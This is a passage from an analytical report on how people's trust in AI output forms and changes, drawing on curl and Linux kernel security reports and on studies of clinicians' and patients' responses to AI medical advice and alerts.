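| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust and describes the total, 87%, as a huge increase from 31% in 2025. The two figures aren't comparable because the 2026 survey asked a new question. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could, without changing her opinion, say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output. Nonusers also seem to have mostly skipped the new question, since so few people chose the last answer.

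Developers' use of AI is consistent with this conditional trust. When developing with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. Developers can spot mistakes more easily in familiar code, and mistakes in a live system do more harm.

Survey answers also suggest that developers can use agents and still be cautious about them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 people in April 2026, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. The share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, but 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This is compatible with the high rate of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users. Anthropic counted sessions rather than developers, so heavy users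 had more influence on its figures. Also, developers who approve actions automatically but watch the agent and interrupt it may not call that autopilot.

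## AI-written bug reports to curl and the Linux kernel

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. As Stenberg writes in *The pressure*, it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl can report it to a small team of maintainers. The team decides whether it is a vulnerability, which an attacker could use to do harm, an ordinary bug, or neither.

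From April 2019, curl paid for vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By January 2024 the team had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities.

### Fewer than one in twenty

Stenberg was already worried about AI by then. Rubbish reports had always existed, but maintainers could usually dismiss them quickly. In December 2023 he received a detailed one in good English, with a proposed fix, about a supposed flaw in how curl handles WebSocket connections. He read the code three times without finding the flaw, then questioned the reporter, whose answers repeatedly included made-up details. He closed the report that afternoon.

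In 2025 the share of confirmed reports fell below 5%. Stenberg began requiring people to say whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who sent what he considered AI slop. He had not yet seen a valid report made with AI's help, according to a post quoted by OSnews. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes how these measures failed. People admitted to using AI in three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open new accounts the next day. He also tried shaming people publicly, which deterred some but not enough.

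AI may not explain the whole decline. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (July 2025) classed about 20% of the year's reports as AI slop and 5% as real vulnerabilities. The other three-quarters were wrong or unimportant but not obviously AI-written, though he suspected AI in many of them. He later suggested that researchers might also have found the easy vulnerabilities in the program's first five years.

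### What it costs to find a real vulnerability

Dividing one by the confirmation rate gives the number of reports the team must read for each vulnerability it confirms. Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. The table assumes three and a half people and one hour.

| Share confirmed | Reports per vulnerability | Hours of work per vulnerability |
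|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 23 |
| 5% | 20 | 70 |
| 1 in 30 | 30 | 105 |

The last row is the low end of what Stenberg described in early 2026, when he put the rate at one in 20 or 30. Some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl. If they spent an hour on every report, they would each see a real vulnerability about every two weeks if 15% of reports were real, and almost every seven weeks if 5% were.

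A maintainer in this position has good reason to become more suspicious of each new report, even if her test for a vulnerability stays the same. Suppose a report looks detailed and plausible on first reading, and real reports look like this six times as often as false ones. If 15% of all reports are real, this one has a 51% chance of being real. If only 5% are real, the chance is 24%, and she would need evidence about twenty times as common in real reports as in false ones to be as confident as before. Her greater suspicion could look like a stricter standard, but it reflects the lower share of real reports.

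AI also made a first impression of a report less informative, as it did with cover letters. If a real report is now only twice as likely as a false one to look plausible, the chance that a plausible-looking report is real falls to about 10%.

### The real reports come back

Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop on January 31, 2026. The project also moved bug reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports came in at first, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of February 12 that AI slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub lacked features the team wanted, and on March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without payments.

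The reports changed within weeks. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the confirmation rate had returned to 15–16%. He could tell from the wording and level of detail that almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

The confirmation rate understates the improvement, because many reports that don't describe a vulnerability still lead to a fix. The table compares the 415 early reports with those from 2026. The 2026 figures combine the confirmation rate from April with the average share of ordinary bugs that Stenberg gives in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post from November. The last row covers 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an AI scanning service run by Anthropic.

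| | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports up to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Reports in 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

About a third of the early reports were of some use, compared with nearly three-fifths in 2026.

The curl team's workload grew even as the reports improved. Assuming the same hour per person for each report, the team's reading time per vulnerability fell by two-thirds, but its total reading time doubled. Each real flaw also needs a patch and a public explanation. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

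### Payments, platforms and better tools

Curl stopped paying for reports and changed platforms twice shortly before the reports improved, so either change might be the cause. Ending payments is the more plausible cause, since people who sent in guesses for money would have lost their reason to do so.

The total number of reports doubled, whereas losing bad reports alone would have reduced it. Suppose the team received 100 reports in some period of 2025, of which 5 were real. Reaching a rate of 15% by losing only bad reports would leave 33 reports. Doubling the total to 200 at a rate of 15.5% gives 31 real vulnerabilities, about six times as many as before. It is hard to see how ending rewards would make people find more.

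While curl still paid rewards, people had also used AI to find all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 13, 2025. Payments can't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase in reports to other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, during the year when curl's rose sharply. An audience member at Stenberg's talk in early 2026 described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid.

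Stenberg credits the tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he says that HackerOne did "basically nothing new" and that many projects that don't use it saw the same change. Asked online what curl had done differently, he replied, posting as bagder (2026), that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He left out the payments. His evidence from other projects is an informal poll he ran on social media, and maintainers with nothing to report may not have answered. Still, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend.

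Ending payments may have discouraged the worst reporters just as better tools arrived. Curl's records aren't enough to separate the two effects, but most of the rise in reports of real vulnerabilities probably came from the tools.

### The same change at the Linux kernel

A private mailing list receives reports of security flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In 2025 the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted about one AI-hallucinated report a week, which he thought was "not bad overall", according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). By March 2026 his opinion of AI reports had changed. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said in an interview quoted by Willison (2026). He said the reports were now good and real at every open-source project.

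Other maintainers date the change differently. Willison quotes Willy Tarreau, who also works on kernel security, as saying that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the past year, an increase he attributed to slop. Since the start of 2026, it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. A maintainer of systemd, a component of many Linux systems, said in a discussion started by hanno (2026) that quality had risen sharply in late 2025. If the change began before curl ended its payments, that is further evidence that the tools caused it.

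In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He complained mainly about duplicates, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). Different people were running the same tools and finding the same flaws, but they couldn't see each other's reports because the list was private. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages or explaining that they had fixed the problem weeks earlier.

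Duplicates give maintainers more to read even when the reports are accurate. If 60% of reports are correct but three people report each flaw, a maintainer reads five reports for every new flaw, only slightly fewer than at curl before AI. Torvalds still called AI tools great, but asked people who used them to add something of their own, such as a patch. Under the kernel's new rules, people were to handle AI-found bugs in public, since others would probably find them anyway.

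The volume may have started to ease in one part of the kernel. In November, Torvalds relayed a claim that fixes there were outpacing new reports, although he thought most other areas had not reached that point. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) also quotes Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer who was giving up most of his reviewing outside the areas he maintains. He said AI had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review".

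Later that month, the kernel project rewrote its reporting guide. Every report must include a reproducer, which is code that triggers the bug, but findings made with AI get extra scrutiny, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). Reporters must test the reproducer and any patch they propose. If the reproducer fails, or the AI can't produce one, the guide's advice is to seriously question whether the report is valid. The project's formal procedure is therefore stricter for AI reports, even though its maintainers consider most of them correct.

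### Why opinion changed so quickly

In about a year, Stenberg went from having seen no valid AI-assisted report to praising the quality of such reports, partly because he could check them. A maintainer can run a reproducer and see whether curl crashes. When Anthropic's scanner found a serious flaw in September 2026, the team confirmed it within hours. Reporters used to find reproducers hard to write, but AI now produces good ones, so AI tools have made each report easier to test while also increasing the number of reports.

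The people who read the reports learn how they turned out, unlike many reviewers of AI code or employers reading cover letters. Curl's maintainers also see many reports. In April 2026 one arrived every 20 hours on average, or about 36 a month, according to Stenberg's weekly email of April 18. If 5% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, a month would bring about two, and the chance of six or more would be less than 1%. At 15.5%, five or six would be normal, so one month could be enough to notice the change.

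Stenberg saw more and more AI reports throughout this period, and his opinion of them fell and rose with their quality. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this well, because he objected more strongly as the bad reports accumulated. But his posts record his opinions, not how he judged matched reports, and he had never dismissed the technology entirely. In January 2024 he expected that useful AI tools for finding flaws would eventually appear. In 2025 he mainly distrusted reports from people who hadn't checked them, and by early 2026 he had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed.

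### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

A reproducer can show that a flaw exists, but people still have to judge whether it matters. In 2022, someone reported that a malicious server could make curl run in an endless loop. Stenberg agreed that this was a bug but decided that it wasn't a vulnerability, because a server could already stall a transfer forever. The reporter disagreed. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a report as a vulnerability, then reversed his decision and called it "just a bug".

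Curl's maintainers have since decided to gradually raise the requirements for the lowest grade of vulnerability, and now treat more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Many AI reports describe combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The 11% confirmation rate for Anthropic's scanner is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 15%. The team confirmed five of the scanner's 45 findings, and if it had confirmed two more under the old rules, the rate would have been 15.6%.

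The higher bar is partly a response to workload. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its members a rest. Since October 26, it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where others can help assess them. The team can't keep raising the bar indefinitely, because a reporter can appeal if it refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalog, and someone else may then list it.

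These changes make curl stricter about minor flaws, but they don't show that it is stricter with AI than with people. Stenberg says the team rarely cares how someone found a problem. The comparison is also no longer possible at curl, because all of the hundreds of reports it received in the months before November involved AI to some extent.

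## Medical advice judged by clinicians and by patients

Doctors can rarely check a computer's warning about a patient as quickly as a curl maintainer can check a bug report by running a reproducer, and they may never find out whether a warning they ignored was right. They have also had years to get used to such warnings. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as flagging any prescription that combines two particular drugs, while newer ones use machine learning or language models. Patients judge AI advice too, when they ask a chatbot about their health and when they learn that their doctor uses AI.

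### Lower ratings but the same diagnoses

In *Do as AI say* (2021), published before ChatGPT existed, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested whether physicians treat the same advice differently when they think it comes from AI. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading such images. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

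Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as AI, roughly half as much as they took off when the advice was wrong. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower with the label, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results are weak evidence that expertise makes people stricter with AI, because the gap between the two groups is only 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, and could easily be due to chance.

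Labeling advice as AI-written made no detectable difference to either group's diagnoses. Both groups did much better when the advice was correct, but 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice. Radiologists could therefore rate advice lower because it was labeled as AI-written and still follow it. There was no sign that they held AI advice to a higher standard before following it.

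van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked for a subtler difference. In their first experiment, 46 people recruited online judged X-rays of arms and legs, and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. They agreed with an AI about as often as with other people, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. From the choices and response times, the researchers estimated how much evidence people gathered before answering, and concluded that they gathered more when the advice came from an AI. A second experiment, in which the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists, gave the same result. But someone who waits for more evidence becomes slower and more careful whichever answer she gives, so this isn't quite a higher bar for accepting AI advice. The participants were also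 not clinicians.

### Ignoring bad advice and ignoring good advice

Researchers can't tell whether a clinician who overrides a computer is being sensible or stubborn unless they know which advice was correct.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists, who examine the digestive tract with a camera, looked for early cancer and its precursors in videos of patients with Barrett's esophagus. They judged the videos once with an AI's help and once without. In 16% of all decisions, the endoscopist gave a wrong answer even though the AI had given the right one.

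The paper's counts also cover cases in which an endoscopist working alone disagreed with the AI. When the AI's help was available, the endoscopist gave its answer in 86 of the 240 cases where it was right (36%) and 20 of the 70 where it was wrong (29%). The difference is small and, with so few cases, may be due to chance. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger collection of decisions (34% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong).

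Some endoscopists ignored correct advice from the AI, although participants rated its predictions as fairly trustworthy in a survey afterwards. In interviews, those who had disregarded the advice often couldn't explain why, except that it "did not feel right". Most had little previous experience with AI in endoscopy, and Roser and colleagues note that nobody has good long-term data on how working with it affects performance.

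### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many alerts often respond to fewer of them, which is known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode 49–96% of alerts. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, a process close to habituation in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

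One study covered 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' alert software followed rules and did not use AI in the current sense. It produced about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

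Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. This may reflect a shortage of time rather than a stricter standard. A clinician who has time to act on an average of 0.6 reminders per visit, however many appear, accepts 20% of them when there are three and 15% when there are four, a drop of 25%, which is close to the observed 30%. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, but yearly patient totals are a poor measure of how rushed each visit was.

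Acceptance was also lower among clinicians who saw more repeats (the same reminder for the same patient within a year), which made up about a quarter of reminders. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of the repeats. A clinician who decided in March that a reminder didn't apply to a patient usually has no reason to decide otherwise in June, so she can ignore the repeat without having become stricter or less attentive.

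To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders month by month. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them. That reminder recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. This is some evidence against desensitization, but the clinicians were already receiving more than 90 other kinds of reminder. If they had grown used to reminders in general, they may have paid little attention to the new ones from the start. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure could have hidden desensitization. They also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

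Clinicians in the New York study ignored most alerts, and ignored more when there were more of them. Nobody checked which alerts were correct, since there were far too many to review by hand, so the study doesn't show how often clinicians were wrong to ignore them.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they dismissed alerts that were irrelevant or badly timed, such as those that appeared when staff opened a patient's chart for another purpose. They still wanted useful alerts, such as a notice that all of a patient's blood tests were back. One participant said the alerts caused no fatigue because they were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. Low fatigue can therefore mean that people have stopped paying attention to the alerts.

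### Two warning systems for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Two machine-learning systems that warn of sepsis have had very different receptions in US hospitals.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that in an independent test, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. People may respond to an alarm about as often as it proves right, which would explain why the 12% and 13% figures are close. But the figures come from different studies, so the match may be a coincidence.

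These alerts can be worth checking even if most are wrong. If 12% are correct and each takes five minutes to check, staff would spend about 42 minutes for each real case, which seems reasonable when a missed case can be fatal. But checking is worthwhile only if staff learn something new from the alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but only 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Many of its alerts therefore probably concerned patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

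Clinicians responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied its use at five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. Nature Medicine later published the study as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022). TREWS flagged 31,591 patients, including 82% of all patients who met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. For 89% of flagged patients, a clinician recorded whether they thought the patient had sepsis.

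The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well clinicians told correct alerts from false ones.

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that clinicians evaluated | about 7,600 | about 20,700 |
| Share they confirmed as sepsis | 71% | about 25% |

This gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c close to zero, so the clinicians were reasonably good at telling the two groups apart and did not lean towards accepting or rejecting alerts. About seven in eight of their dismissals were correct, but they dismissed alerts for about 2,200 patients who had sepsis by the researchers' criteria. Some of these dismissals may have been reasonable at the time, since the system is meant to warn of sepsis early and clinicians recorded only whether the patient had it at that moment.

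Clinicians with more experience of TREWS were more willing to use it. Those who had recently responded to an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one for a sepsis patient within three hours, and they were less likely to dismiss correct alerts. But clinicians were less likely to evaluate a new alert in time when there had been many alerts over the previous 24 hours. Repeated exposure may therefore make clinicians more responsive through practice, but less responsive when alerts are frequent.

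Henry and colleagues did not follow individual clinicians from their first alert, so the recent users may have been enthusiasts. The analysis of dismissals also covered only patients with sepsis. If experienced users also confirmed more alerts for patients without sepsis, they had become more lenient rather than better at recognizing good advice.

The clinicians may also have had expectations formed by older software. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of TREWS users at a community hospital, notes that the hospital had previously used a rule-based pop-up for sepsis.

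### An AI adviser in Nairobi clinics

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ignored some good advice from an AI tool at first and later followed more of it. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician had to acknowledge a red alert, which appeared as a pop-up, but she could leave her decision unchanged.

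With an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff audited 100 of that version's responses and rated 85 good or outstanding and none unsafe. They also found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and useful feedback.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) examines the new version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda randomly assigned about half of the clinicians in each clinic to use it. For the other clinicians, the software ran in the background without showing its alerts, so the researchers knew which visits would have triggered one.

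The main measure of response was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35–40% whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good. After technical fixes and a coaching campaign, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool, also looked for errors in a sample of visits. The table shows how often they found a significant error, by the last color the AI gave to that part of the visit.

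| Last color | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colors were a useful guide to problems in diagnosis and treatment, but not in the choice of tests. Even for treatment, the physicians found errors in a third of the visits that ended green. The physicians also often disagreed about what counted as an error.

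Clinicians had practical reasons for ignoring even alerts that easily met their standards. Some alerts arrived slowly because the system was overloaded with requests. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Even a prompt alert could come after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

Exposure alone probably didn't cause the change. During the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement, and those who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than the other group would have. Penda made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts that month. From March, it also asked respected colleagues to promote the tool and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Because these measures came close together, the study can't show which worked.

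Ranking clinicians by how many red alerts they resolve could also encourage them to follow advice they think is wrong. If they had mostly done so to please managers, care would not necessarily have improved. But during the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the differences were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Following more of the advice therefore seems to have helped on average, although clinicians may not have become better at spotting bad alerts.

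Clinicians who saw the AI's alerts also learned from the tool. The share of their visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among the other clinicians. Assuming that every visit that ended red had also started red, clinicians who saw the alerts left about 83% of the visits that started red unresolved at the beginning of the study and 57% at the end. So they triggered fewer alerts and acted on a larger share of them. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts had begun to slip back by the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they may have been disengaged.

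OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study lasted only eleven weeks, and no clinician received similar alerts from a human colleague. As with the sepsis warnings, the study can therefore show how clinicians' responses to the AI changed or differed, but not whether they were stricter with it than they would have been with a person.

### Patients' early resistance

Patients usually can't judge a diagnosis on its merits, so they have to decide whether to trust the person or system that made it. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less willing to book a diagnosis by a machine than one by a human, and would pay more for the human one. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", a belief that a machine can't account for what is unique about each patient.

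A survey two years later found people more evenly divided. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 US adults in early 2021 to imagine that they might have leukemia or a sleep disorder. After the researchers weighted the answers to match the US population, 52.9% chose a specialist doctor and 47.1% chose a clinic where an AI would make the diagnosis. People were more likely to choose the AI if their own doctor told them that studies had proved it more accurate, but the disease they imagined made no significant difference.

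The two studies used different participants and questions, so they don't show that resistance was fading. In Robertson and colleagues' preliminary interviews, most of the 24 patients wanted to see only the cancer specialist even after hearing that the AI was more accurate.

### Using AI and knowing about it

Patients may now be more likely to encounter AI as something their doctor uses. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, described a doctor of average experience to 1,762 Americans in June 2024 and varied the information about the doctor's use of AI such as ChatGPT. The table shows how willing participants were to seek the doctor's help.

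| Description of the doctor | Willingness, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

Chen and Cui's main analysis combines the first two groups and compares them with the last two. Promising not to use AI made the doctor more attractive, so this comparison somewhat overstates the effect for a doctor who starts mentioning AI after saying nothing about it.

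The gap in trust between doctors who used AI and those who didn't was smaller among people who used AI more often (p < 0.001). The gap was larger among people who said they knew more about AI, but the evidence for this is much weaker (p = 0.08). People who used AI often also tended to say they knew a lot about it (correlation 0.61), so the two opposite patterns could easily apply to the same person. The knowledge result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

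Chen and Cui suggest that, if both results are real, using AI makes people comfortable with it and gives them a more accurate idea of its strengths. People who say they know a lot may be more aware of its risks, or they may overestimate their knowledge and underestimate the AI. The researchers didn't test what people actually knew.

Frequent users may also have trusted AI before they started using it, which would make their gap smaller even if using AI had changed nobody's mind. Chen and Cui questioned each person only once, so they can't rule this out.

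### When the doctor looks at the AI's answer

Patients' reactions also depend on what the AI does and when the doctor consults it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants. People imagined four visits to an eye doctor, who worked without AI, used AI to highlight features in eye images, or also used it to suggest a diagnosis.

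In the first experiment, people's trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. They also felt that a doctor who used AI for diagnosis was less likely to consider their individual circumstances. Yet their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly among the three groups.

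Many participants worried that the doctor would rely too heavily on the AI, and some suggested that the doctor should reach a judgment before seeing its answer. The second experiment tested this suggestion. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it only highlighted features. When the doctor assessed the images first, the difference shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant. The order had no clear effect on willingness to follow the advice (p = 0.07).

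Patients have reason to distrust a doctor who looks at the AI's answer too early. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray, and many followed it when it was wrong. These patients may therefore be judging the doctor's independence rather than the AI's quality, so more exposure to accurate AI would not necessarily remove their concern.

The participants only imagined the visits, and most were students in their twenties, many of whom also had jobs. The researchers excluded people who misremembered how the doctor had used the AI, though including them gave the same pattern in the second experiment. Real patients might pay less attention to how a doctor uses AI, or more if their own sight were at risk.

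### Following advice without valuing it more

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested what people do after a chatbot gives them personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most of the 2,302 UK participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

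At that point, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, while 59.5% of the control group said they had followed advice from their chat about hobbies. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how easy it is to follow a friendly suggestion, or to report having followed it. The researchers relied on participants' own reports and didn't check whether they had acted on the advice.

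People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Those with the most severe problems were the least likely to report following the advice, but 62% of them still did. The potential consequences of the advice made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. However, the researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, and their software replaced the few responses it flagged as possibly harmful.

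People may follow advice without rating it highly. Just after the conversation, participants rated the advice on qualities such as its safety, concreteness and value. Only their intention to follow it and how surprising they found it clearly predicted whether they later followed it. Two or three weeks later, people who had discussed a personal problem were no more likely than the control group to think the advice had made them feel better, and their well-being was no better. Someone who takes a daily walk on a chatbot's advice may do so because it is easy, or because she already meant to, without thinking much of the advice.

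Radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated AI advice lower than human advice but followed it just as often. Because the difference appeared in their ratings and not in their diagnoses, a study that recorded only one of these would have missed part of the result. Studies of exposure also need both measures, since a person's ratings could rise over several months while her behavior stays the same, or the other way round.

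In the UK trial, people with more chatbot experience were somewhat more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, though the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. They may have learned how to get useful answers, or been more willing to trust a chatbot from the start. The trial also had no human adviser, so it can't show how often people would have followed advice from a doctor or a friend.

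Luettgau and colleagues followed the same people for weeks, but each person had only one conversation, so the trial did not measure the effect of repeated advice. In the Google DeepMind study described earlier, participants did return, and they became slightly more willing to accept a chatbot's advice over five days, but the study concerned relationships rather than medicine. To find out how patients' standards change, researchers would have to follow the same patients through several consultations, with some advice from a doctor and some from an AI.
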